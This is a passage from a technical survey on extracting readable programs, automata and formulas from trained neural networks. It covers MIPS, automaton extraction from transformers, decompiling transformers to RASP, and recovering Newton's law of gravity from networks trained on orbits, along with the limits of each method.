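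Next, MIPS collects the hidden states and looks for clusters. The binary adder's hidden states form four clusters, which MIPS represents with two bits. It tries all 24 ways of assigning the bit pairs to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. In that program, one bit is the output and the other is the carry. On other tasks, the hidden states form a regular grid, which MIPS converts to integers. For example, one-dimensional points at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all separated by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

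The two MLPs are now lookup tables, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce them. For the adder, four clusters and four possible pairs of input bits give a table with 16 rows. The old output bit makes no difference, and only the total of the other three bits matters, so the table shrinks to four rows.

| Old carry plus the two input bits | New output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
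| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS turns the two columns into the adder's two lines of code, the XOR and the carry rule. For integers, it fits a linear formula or runs a brute-force search, which researchers also use on physical data. Finally, it puts the formulas in a loop over the inputs and prints the result as Python.

Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a program verifier, to prove that the extracted adder is correct for all binary numbers. This proof is about the program, whereas Anselmi's was about a network's weights. The claim that the program matches the network still depends on the clusters and on tests.

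MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, meaning that its program made no errors. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved, including binary addition. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts at each task and saw only short lists of example inputs and outputs. This comparison is now out of date. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs that extracted controllers are correct.

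Some of MIPS's failures came from noise, which put a few wrong integers in the lookup table. On other tasks, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network stored a continuous quantity, so the assumption of a finite set of states did not hold. MIPS also failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7, although a Moore machine for base 3 needs only six states. The benchmark favoured MIPS because it left out tasks on which training did not reach 100 per cent accuracy. Because MIPS trains its own small networks, the results do not show how well it would explain a network trained for another purpose.

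### Automata from transformers

A transformer does not carry a hidden state from one symbol to the next, so it is less obvious what counts as its state. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the activations just before the output layer as the state and applied an extended version of Weiss and colleagues' method. They trained one-layer transformers on seven small languages, three times each. For five of the languages, extraction recovered the correct machine every time.

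An automaton extracted from a network can describe the language the network was supposed to learn but not what the network does. This happened with parity, the language of bit strings with an odd number of ones. On average, these transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols, and near the end of 100-symbol strings they did no better than chance. Yet in two of the three runs, the extraction returned the correct automaton for parity. Across the three runs, the extracted automata matched the network's late predictions only about half the time. Presumably the search for counterexamples stopped before it reached strings long enough for the network to fail.

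Extraction was more informative about transformers trained only on valid strings. For the language of strings made up only of ones, such a transformer never sees a zero in training. The extracted machine had no state for strings that already contain a zero, and it exactly matched the transformer's predictions in the last ten positions of the test strings, all of which the transformer got wrong.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, work indirectly by building a continuous-state model that imitates the transformer and running L* on that model. Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting automaton describes the imitation rather than the transformer.

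Like heat maps and autoencoders, clusters in a transformer's activations need a comparison with an untrained network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on symbols from a random process with four hidden states and known probabilities of moving between them. X then grouped the activations into four clusters, estimated those probabilities from the moves between clusters, and measured the error with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

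| How much the symbols reveal about the hidden state | Trained | Untrained | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Less | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Least | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

In the easiest case, the clusters represented the process well, but training contributed almost nothing to this result. Training clearly helped only in the middle case.

### When there is no small automaton

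The main objection to automaton extraction is that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units. Strictly speaking, any recurrent network that runs on a real computer is a finite automaton. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives an upper bound of 2ᵏᴰ states for D hidden numbers of k bits each. For the two-unit adder at 32 bits, this bound is about 18 billion billion, but four states are enough because nearly all of them are interchangeable.

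Other tasks allow much less merging. An automaton that checks two kinds of brackets, nested up to 20 deep, needs a separate state for every possible sequence of open brackets, which is more than two million states. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) reports the same exponential growth with depth for a class of nested grammars.

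Transformers can require even larger automata. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that some transformers can count to 2 to the power 2ᴺ while their size grows only polynomially with N, and that an equivalent automaton must be doubly exponentially larger. At N = 10, the count exceeds 10³⁰⁸. They also prove that checking whether two transformers accept the same language is EXPSPACE-complete, so under standard assumptions every algorithm takes doubly exponential time on some cases. But the proofs use specially constructed transformers with a simplified form of attention, so they don't establish how many states an automaton needs to match a typical trained transformer.

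Evidence from real data is mixed. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) trained recurrent networks to inflect words (such as "run" to "runs"), with a penalty that encourages automaton-like behaviour, and clustered the hidden states into transducers. For nine languages, the extracted transducers' accuracy was within five percentage points of that of transducers linguistics students had built by hand. For Cebuano, both were 86.5 per cent accurate, but the extracted transducer had 280 states and the students' had 30. The method did badly at predicting pronunciation from spelling, with 20 per cent accuracy for French. One reason is that a network reading from left to right has to output a sound for the "c" in "cent" before it reaches the "e".

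An approximate automaton can be much smaller. *PrefixGuard* (2026) pairs automata with recurrent networks that warn when an AI agent is likely to fail. The automata had about 5 to 32 states and kept 91 per cent of the networks' score for ranking risk. An engineer can also use them to compare runs. In one example, a failed run reached a high-risk state and returned to it six steps later, while a successful run stayed in a low-risk state. On web-browsing tasks, however, only 37 to 76 per cent of the automata's alerts matched the networks' alerts.

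The memory can also be moved outside the network. Papazov and colleagues trained small controllers that read and write symbols on an unlimited grid, one cell at a time, like a person doing long multiplication on squared paper. The controller only has to track its place in the procedure. Eleven states are enough for binary addition and 32 for multiplication, although no finite automaton without such a grid can multiply numbers of unlimited length. After training on 25 worked binary additions with at most three digits per number, some controllers passed every test with 5,000-digit numbers.

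Papazov and colleagues extract an automaton by linking hidden states that lie within a small distance of each other, then merging the resulting groups until each has one successor per symbol. If this leads to a contradiction, they halve the distance and start again. They then prove that the extracted controller carries out the schoolbook method for numbers of any length.

Tests alone could not establish this. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller that behaves correctly on every sum of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. Two ordinary automata with m and n states are equivalent if they agree on every string shorter than m + n symbols. For controllers with an unlimited grid, Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient test length in general.

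The correctness proofs apply to the neural controller only if no further run would change the extracted graph. In the experiment, the graph stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which supports this assumption but does not prove it.

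## From a small transformer to a readable program

Describing a transformer that counts or looks things up may require an enormous automaton, but a program built from the transformer's own operations can be much shorter.

### RASP and Tracr

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, proposed a language for such programs called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) describes a RASP program as starting from two sequences, the input tokens and their positions. A select operation marks the pairs of positions that satisfy some rule, such as each position and the one just before it. For each position, an aggregate operation then combines the values at the positions paired with it, usually by averaging. Together, select and aggregate perform the same kind of computation as an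 attention head. Element-wise operations compute a new value at each position from values already there, as an MLP layer does.

For example, a program can count how often each token occurs in the sequence 1 5 1 2. For each position, it selects all the positions that hold the same token and counts them. The result is 2 1 2 1.

Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles a RASP program into a working transformer. It writes the select rules into attention matrices and the element-wise functions into lookup tables. These transformers are useful for testing interpretability methods because the program each one implements is known. However, *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) points out that Tracr assumes design features that current language models lack, such as a separate vector for each absolute position.

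Converting a network into a program is harder than the reverse. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) made it easier by restricting the transformer's design so that the trained network converts automatically into Python. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary small transformers, modelled on GPT-2 and trained by standard methods, and calls the conversion decompilation.

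### An exact translation

Their dialect, D-RASP, has two starting variables, token and pos. At each position, token is a list with a 1 for the token that is there and 0 for every other token, and pos does the same for the position number. A select operation takes a query variable q and a key variable k and computes a score for each position i and each position j up to i:

score(i, j) = q(i)ᵀ · A · k(j)

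Here A is a table with a row for each possible query value and a column for each possible key value. An aggregate operation uses softmax to turn the scores into attention weights, which are larger for higher scores and add up to 1. It then takes the weighted average. Finally, project operations turn variables into scores for each possible output token, and the program adds these scores up.

The translation works because a transformer builds up its activations by addition. At each position it keeps one list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. Before the first layer, the list is E·token + P·pos, where E and P hold the learned vectors for tokens and positions. An attention head with query matrix Q and key matrix K compares two positions by computing

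(E·token + P·pos)ᵀ · QᵀK · (E·token + P·pos)

Multiplying this out gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each becomes a select operation. In the first, the table A is EᵀQᵀKE, which has one row and one column per token. A person can see from this table which tokens attend to which, though the four matrices it comes from mean little by themselves.

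Layer normalization gets in the way. Before each attention or MLP step, the transformer subtracts the mean of the list and divides by its standard deviation. The divisor depends on all the terms at once, so they no longer separate. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the division:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β → (x − mean) · γ′ + β

They prove that if this replacement changes nothing, some D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the transformer, and the program's parameters follow from the transformer's weights. In practice, they train the constants γ′ and check how closely the altered model matches the original.

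The exact program is usually far too long to read. Each attention head makes a new averaged copy of every existing variable, so with four heads the 2 starting variables become 10. Passing each of these through the MLP separately adds 10 more, for a total of 20. Every further layer multiplies the total by ten, so a model with four layers and four heads has 20,000 variables. The number of select operations grows faster, because each head needs one for every pair of variables. The fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables, so it needs 2,000 × 2,000 × 4, or 16 million, select operations. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer model with four heads.

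### Pruning and naming

Huang and colleagues never write the long program out. They first prune connections between whole components, each of which stands for many lines, and expand only what is left into separate paths and then into separate select operations. Every connection has a gate. Closing it replaces whatever the connection carried with a constant, so nothing about the input gets through. Training sets the gates to minimize

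(difference between the pruned and original outputs) + λ · (number of connections kept)

A larger λ gives a shorter program that is usually less accurate. Huang and colleagues try many values and choose the shortest faithful program, meaning one that matches the model on at least 90 per cent of random inputs. A program matches on an input only if it gives the same top prediction as the model at every position that counted in training, so a single differing token in a long copied string is a mismatch.

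The remaining tables contain learned numbers. Where possible, the method replaces each table with a named pattern, or primitive, from a small library. The primitive k==q selects positions where the key equals the query, and k==q−1 selects the position just before. The library also has primitives for MLPs, such as one that puts a 1 at the largest entry of a list and 0 everywhere else.

Primitives replaced only 34 per cent of the select operations in the published programs, 30 per cent of the project operations and 19 per cent of the MLP operations. To understand the rest, a person has to look at a heat map of the table or at sample inputs and outputs. "Readable" therefore often means that a researcher can, with some effort, work out what a line does.

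### Two extracted programs

For finding the most frequent letter in a string, the extracted program has three lines. In words, they are:

1. Average the token variable over all positions so far.
2. Use each letter's average as its score, and ignore the special markers.
3. Output the letter with the highest score.

For example, the model receives the string b a b c with a start marker before it and a separator after it. At the separator, the program averages over all six positions. The letter b gets 2/6 and a and c get 1/6 each, so the output is b. The one-layer and four-layer models both reduce to this program, the four-layer model from 16,201,616 lines. The program matched each model on about 99 per cent of inputs or more.

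Copying a string takes two rounds of attention. In the first, each position attends to the position before it (k==q−1) and stores the token there. In the second, the current position attends to the position whose stored token equals the current token (k==q) and outputs the token at that position. The steps for the input 7 3 9 are as follows.

| Current token | Matching position | Output |
|---|---|---|
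| separator | the first token, by a special rule | 7 |
| 7 | the 3, which comes after a 7 | 3 |
| 3 | the 9, which comes after a 3 | 9 |
| 9 | the separator, which comes after a 9 | stop |

In the last row, the lookup finds no ordinary token, so a built-in bias toward the stop marker determines the output. The program matched the model on 94 per cent of inputs.

The program also shows why the task needs strings without repeated tokens. In 7 3 7 9, both the 3 and the 9 follow a 7, so the lookup would return a mixture of the two. Researchers already knew this lookup mechanism as an induction head and had found it in language models by hand, but the method recovered it automatically.

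Another program checks brackets nested at most four deep. It counts brackets, whereas an automaton would change state. It averages over all positions to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. There is only one start marker, so its share equals that of a single bracket. Another bracket may open if the opening share minus the closing share is less than four times the marker's share. No primitive matched this step, and Huang and colleagues worked out the rule from sample inputs.

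### Length generalization

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They compared the models that still worked on long inputs with those that did not.

| Tasks | Generalized | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

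The three algorithmic failures were parity, copying strings with repeated tokens, and binary addition. Recurrent networks with a few units can learn addition for numbers of any length, but the best transformer here got only half the sums right even at the lengths it had trained on.

The same pattern held within tasks that had more than one model available. Two transformers learned to copy unique tokens perfectly up to length 50. The two-layer model reached 99 per cent on the longest inputs and decompiled, while the four-layer model scored zero on those inputs and did not decompile.

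Huang and colleagues also trained ten models per task from different random starts, and here the split was less clean. On one task, two models were successfully decompiled although none of the ten generalized. On another, all ten generalized but only seven were successfully decompiled.

Theorists had already conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle long ones if a short RASP program solves the task. The copying program gives an idea of why, since none of its steps depends on the string's length. Much of the evidence concerns C-RASP, a dialect whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP, with rounded values and no position variable, computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) cites a related theorem that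 fixed-precision transformers with k layers recognize exactly the same languages as C-RASP programs of depth k.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that, given any language a finite automaton can recognize, decides whether a C-RASP program exists for it. In the paper's experiments, the answer predicted length generalization better than earlier classifications did. It also separates two languages that look almost the same, one consisting of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and the other of ab and aabb. Transformers generalized very differently on the two, which no earlier theory explained.

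These results are about which programs exist. Decompilation adds evidence that trained models contain these programs. A model could instead have answered correctly on long inputs by some tangled method.

### Why decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues think their method failed on models that did not generalize because those models rely on a patchwork of heuristics, which leaves no short program to extract. Two checks partly support this. When they kept the original layer normalization, which removes the method's main assumption, most of the models that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. They also took six models that were almost perfect on inputs up to length 50 and poor on longer ones, and looked for programs that matched the models only up to length 50. Pruning now succeeded for three of them. For the other three, replacing layer normalization still destroyed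 nearly all agreement with the original model, so their mechanism seems to be complicated even where they give the right answers.

The other reading is that a short program exists and the method missed it. Huang and colleagues accept that this can happen if layer normalization matters or the MLPs do not split into separate parts. For all five formal languages on which a model generalized but did not decompile, the method failed at the layer-normalization step. The failure on brackets nested at most three deep looks very much like a miss, because the method succeeded for depths two, four and twelve, and changing one number in the depth-four program would make it solve depth three. The depth-three model may have learned something different, but the task itself is very unlikely to rule out a short program.

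In another of the five languages, a string is valid if its last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Theoretical results imply that no C-RASP program recognizes this language, so the first reading is more plausible here. The model classified every test string correctly, but the test set contained no cases chosen to be hard. A failed decompilation is therefore weak evidence about a model unless theory or a closely related task indicates what to expect.

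### What a 90 per cent match leaves open

A program that passes the test can still differ from the model on one input in ten, and it doesn't show how the model handles those inputs, which may be the ones that matter most. On average the programs matched the model on 95 per cent of inputs. For two of them, replacing the learned tables with primitives made the program easier to read but reduced the match from 92 to 80 per cent and from 94 to 86 per cent, below the threshold.

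Raising the threshold would be of limited help, because random inputs seldom include the rare ones that cause failures. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained transformers of Friedman and colleagues' restricted design on the counting task described above. One extracted program was right on every sampled test input, but a logic solver searching for errors found that it outputs 6 when given seven copies of the number 4. The code shows that the program counts to seven correctly but can't output 7, which is missing from its list of possible answers because no training example had needed it.

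Lee and colleagues then ran a similar model on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens and found 42 errors, about one in 8,000. They added training examples with high counts, and five retrained models made no errors. Exhaustive checks like this are possible only for very short inputs.

Readable code can also hide mistakes in its learned weights. Lee and colleagues examined one such program, which should list the values in its input from most to least frequent. Given 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, it returned 4 4 1 instead of 4 3 1. For the second place, the code correctly counts four 4s. It then multiplies this count by learned weights, which takes 8.6 points off the score for 3 but only 1.4 off the score for 4, so 4 scores highest again. D-RASP programs with learned tables could have the same weakness.

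Even a perfect match between outputs does not determine the program. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two RASP programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One tests for the pair with a single joint rule, and the other tests for each letter separately and combines the results. In tests on all 30 strings of up to four letters, their outputs are identical at all 98 positions. Decompilation is less prone to this problem than methods that use only outputs, because it starts from the weights. It can distinguish two versions of a model that were saved at different points in training and copy strings about equally well. The earlier version compares pairs of tokens by adding two attention scores, while the later one first combines three tokens in an MLP.

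### Programs and circuits

Pruning a transformer in this way is close to circuit discovery, and Huang and colleagues borrowed their pruning algorithm from that field. But a circuit usually covers only inputs of one length and one template. In the copying task, the next token to copy might be anywhere in the input, so a circuit would connect the output to every position, and a longer string would need a new circuit. The program replaces all these connections with one aggregate operation that works at any length. It also names an operation for each remaining part, whereas a circuit only shows that the part matters.

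Programs can be less ambiguous than circuits because they do not record which head or layer carries out each step. Ten models trained to find the most frequent letter left seven different graphs after pruning, but all ten gave the same program. Some ambiguity can remain, as when seven decompiled models that copy strings with no repeated pair of neighbouring tokens gave seven graphs and four programs.

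### Language models

Huang and colleagues did not apply their method to language models, and no one seems to have published an attempt as of early December 2026. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data includes so much grammar and factual knowledge. It might still contain short programs for particular tasks, as the induction heads found in language models suggest. Their method also assumes absolute position vectors, which most current models no longer use. Layer normalization may be less of an obstacle, because other researchers have fine-tuned language models to work without its division step, with little loss in performance. However, a program extracted from a fine-tuned model would describe the original only approximately.

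Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried something less ambitious on real language models. They showed another language model examples of where an attention head attends and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150. The best program for a head was usually one written for a different head, so the programs are better seen as a shared library than as explanations of individual heads.

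They then replaced the original attention patterns in the models with the programs. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16 per cent on average. Many of these heads attend mostly to the first token and contribute little. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, switching heads off did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were switched off. In GPT-2 and a Llama model with 3 billion weights, replacing heads did less damage than switching them off at every level tested, which is better evidence that the programs capture something the models use. The programs predict only where a head attends. Learned weights still determine what information the head moves and everything the MLPs do.

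It may also be possible to study a small model and apply the result to a large one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work in the same way without first explaining either one. They make variants of each model by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour, then check whether activations are as similar between variants of different models as between variants of the same model. The test distinguished transformers built from six known RASP programs for the same task. On sentences where a model has to work out who received something, Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights scored as similar to each other and mostly different from GPT-2, which agrees with the circuits other researchers had already found in these models. A high score justifies applying the small model's explanation to the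 large one, but researchers still have to find that explanation first.

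## Recovering the law of gravity from networks trained on orbits

Automata and RASP programs describe networks that process symbols. A network that predicts the positions of planets works with measured quantities, so the natural thing to extract from it is an equation. Here physicists already know the right one. Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r as

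F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. One network trained on orbits yielded this law. Another, which also predicted orbits well, yielded nonsense, and researchers disagree about why.

### Symbolic regression

Ordinary regression fixes the form of a formula, such as a straight line, and fits its constants. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. The user chooses the variables and the allowed operations, and the program looks for a combination that is accurate and short. With M possible symbols there are Mᴸ strings of length L, so MIPS could search very short formulas by brute force, but longer ones need a more efficient search. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source library that evolves several populations of formulas while simplifying them and tuning their constants.

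Suppose the forces at distances 1, 2, 4 and 5, rounded to whole numbers, are 100, 25, 6 and 4. Three candidate formulas are:

| Formula | Symbols | Predictions at 1, 2, 4, 5 | Mean squared error | Prediction at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85/r | 3 | 85, 42.5, 21.25, 17 | 233 | 8.5 |
| 100/r² | 5 | 100, 25, 6.25, 4 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 100/r² + (r − 1)(r − 2)(r − 5)/24 | 19 | 100, 25, 6, 4 | 0 | 16 |

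The longest formula fits perfectly, but only because it reproduces the rounding error at distance 4, and its prediction at distance 10 is badly wrong. To avoid choosing such a formula, PySR gives each one a score. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) describes this score as the gain in accuracy over the previous, simpler formula divided by the added complexity. The second formula scores highest because it removes nearly all the error with two more symbols, while the third needs another fourteen to remove the remaining 0.016.

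### A network with a place for the force

Lemos and colleagues used NASA's data on the orbits of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals. They trained a network on 30 years of data and kept three more years for validation.

Their graph network treats each body as a node and each of the 465 pairs of bodies as an edge. For every pair, the same MLP takes the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number for each body, and outputs a vector. The network adds up the vectors for a body and divides the total by that body's number to predict its acceleration. Training adjusts the MLP's weights and the bodies' numbers together, except the Sun's number, which is fixed at 1.

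This design builds in a good deal of physics. Dividing by the body's number follows Newton's second law, force = mass × acceleration, with the vector as the force and the number as the mass. The two bodies in a pair receive equal and opposite vectors, as the third law requires. Because the MLP is given displacements rather than positions, its output doesn't depend on where the solar system is in space. Random rotations of the training data push the network towards treating all directions alike. The network still had to learn the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance.

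Lemos and colleagues then ran PySR on 500 inputs and outputs of the MLP, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Newton's law scored highest among more than 100 million formulas.

The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The network's small errors at each half-hour step built up, and its orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. Lemos and colleagues attribute the formula's advantage to symbolic regression's strong preference for simplicity. An MLP can deviate slightly from the true function anywhere in its range, and a formula with one constant can't reproduce most of those errors. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the MLP with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The predicted orbits were then as accurate as those from Newton's law with the true masses.

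A formula that is more accurate than the network it was extracted from is not completely faithful to that network, because the two must differ wherever the network is wrong. This is fine for a physicist studying planets, but someone who wanted to know how the network fails would learn little from the formula.

Earlier claims to have found laws of physics without assuming any have been criticized. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, argued that the measure of fit in an earlier symbolic-regression system already encoded Hamilton's equations, a reformulation of Newton's mechanics. Lemos and colleagues list their assumptions and argue that nobody can discover a theory without some. But their success is little evidence of whether an ordinary network would find the law, because they had built a part of their network to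 represent the force and so knew where to look for it.

### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried a general-purpose network without this help. They simulated 10 million solar systems, divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was only about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet does not move.

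Orbits can be predicted accurately without Newton's law. Kepler did so by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them by a force that also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the transformer further (fine-tuning) to output the force on a planet. For our solar system, with 1 per cent of the forces as training data, it predicted the forces poorly.

They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated two-body systems. They ran PySR on its predictions for five random samples of 1,000 points, with the true masses and distance as variables.

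| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five do not mention distance at all.

The fault could have been in the data or in PySR, so Vafa and colleagues ran a control that they call an oracle. It is given the true state of each system (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities) and predicts a force from the two training points with the most similar states. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, which shows that the formula search works when the predictions depend on the right quantities. But the oracle had an advantage over the transformer, which had to infer the masses from positions.

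Vafa and colleagues go a bit far in concluding that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. According to their appendix, the five samples are random draws from one test set, so the same fine-tuned network produced all the predictions. PySR always returns its best candidate, and when no short formula fits, that candidate depends on which data were drawn. The results are better evidence that no short formula in mass and distance describes the network's predictions.

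### The inductive bias probe

A single fine-tuning task could be a poor test, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test. They define a world model as a rule that assigns a state to every input, where the correct output for any task depends only on the state. For example, in the automaton that accepts strings with an even number of a's, "aa" and "b" lead to the same state. If a network has learned this world model and fine-tuning teaches it to output 1 for "aa", it should also output 1 for "b".

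The inductive bias probe repeats this many times. A researcher invents a small dataset whose outputs depend only on the state, fine-tunes a copy of the network on it and records the copy's predictions for other inputs. A small dataset leaves many answers open, so the probe does not mark predictions right or wrong. It measures which inputs the network treats alike, using two quantities when the number of states is finite:

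respecting state = probability of the same prediction for two inputs in the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − probability of the same prediction for two inputs in different states

A network that gives every input the same answer scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second. This probe uses only the network's behaviour, whereas other researchers look for internal models in the activations, for example by searching for the beliefs of an ideal observer.

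Orbits have infinitely many states, so Vafa and colleagues checked whether the pairs of inputs that led to similar predictions from the transformer were the same pairs that did so for the oracle. After they fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets, the pairs mostly differed. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

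Vafa and colleagues also found weak results for Othello, where the state is the position on the board. The transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while an untrained transformer given the same fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84. They suggest that networks keep only enough of the board to work out the legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often gave a wrong board with the right set of legal moves.

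Other evidence about Othello suggests the opposite. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that earlier researchers could read the board from a transformer's activations with a linear probe, and that editing the activations along the probe's directions changed the moves the transformer predicted. The two findings are compatible if a network uses its representation of the board to choose moves but a short fine-tuning run on random labels does not use that representation.

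The claim that the inductive bias probe predicts usefulness also has a problem, because networks with better probe scores did worse on three new Othello tasks, such as telling which colour has more pieces. Vafa and colleagues report that these networks did better, but they print the correlations without signs. Recomputing them from the published scores for all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives negative correlations with accuracy, from about −0.5 to −0.96. The trained transformer scored lower than the untrained one for distinguishing boards, yet it got the majority colour right 96 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for the untrained one. A low score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned nothing useful about the state.

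### Tokens, noise and attention

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the embeddings in Vafa and colleagues' transformer and found a more basic failure. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random embedding, so the network has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are close together in space. Liu and colleagues searched the trained embeddings for a direction that tracks the true coordinate, and the best one had an R² of about 0.86 for both x and y. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) When plotted in these learned coordinates, a circular orbit breaks up into four fuzzy clouds. Because the network can't measure distance accurately, it will struggle to compute a force that depends on distance.

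In smaller experiments with points moving back and forth along a line, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins thus takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers avoids the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and got worse predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. When a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, small mistakes can grow until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies away, whereas bins keep every prediction within bounds. To fix this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learns to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the best amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than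 tokens at every training set size they tried.

The network still did not represent forces precisely, and this changed only when Liu and colleagues restricted its attention to the two latest positions. Over a short time step Δt, the laws of motion give

next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · Δt²

so a network that sees only two positions needs something like the acceleration to predict well. With 100 positions it has another option, which is to work out the ellipse and continue along it. Linear probes on the activations fit this account.

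| Positions the network can see | Best R² for force | R² for the ellipse's shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer context also predicted more accurately. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the ellipse, so Liu and colleagues had to impose the short context.

Like the earlier probes on BERT and Pythia, these probes need a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) recommends comparing a probe's score with a floor, the score that simple inputs already achieve, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the Sun's position and gravitational strength are fixed, so the force depends only on the planet's current position, which is an input. The floor may therefore be high. Because both networks receive the current position, the reversal between the two rows is more convincing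 than any single value.

### How much the failure shows

Extracting a formula from a network can show that its accurate predictions don't rely on a compact law, which an accuracy test would miss. But a nonsensical formula may also come from the fine-tuning, or from asking for something that can't be determined from the information the network was given.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, and Lemos and colleagues call the masses of bodies with little influence on others "unidentifiable". In Vafa and colleagues' main simulations, planets did not affect each other, so the transformer could not have learned a planet's mass from its path. It could infer the mass only from the two labelled forces that each test system contributed to the fine-tuning data. A second experiment largely answers this objection. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with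 similar masses, whose paths do reveal the masses, and PySR still returned an incorrect formula, m₁/exp(r).

How a network is pretrained on orbits affects how well it later predicts the direction of the force. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several transformers on 25 forces per orbit and measured how well the predicted directions matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means a right angle on average. A plain next-token transformer scored 0.337. One that used positions relative to the star, and had also learned to predict how its activations change as a planet moves, scored 0.544. Each figure comes from a single pretraining run. Even the better network was far from perfect, although this task was easier than recovering the law because the direction of the force does not depend on the masses.

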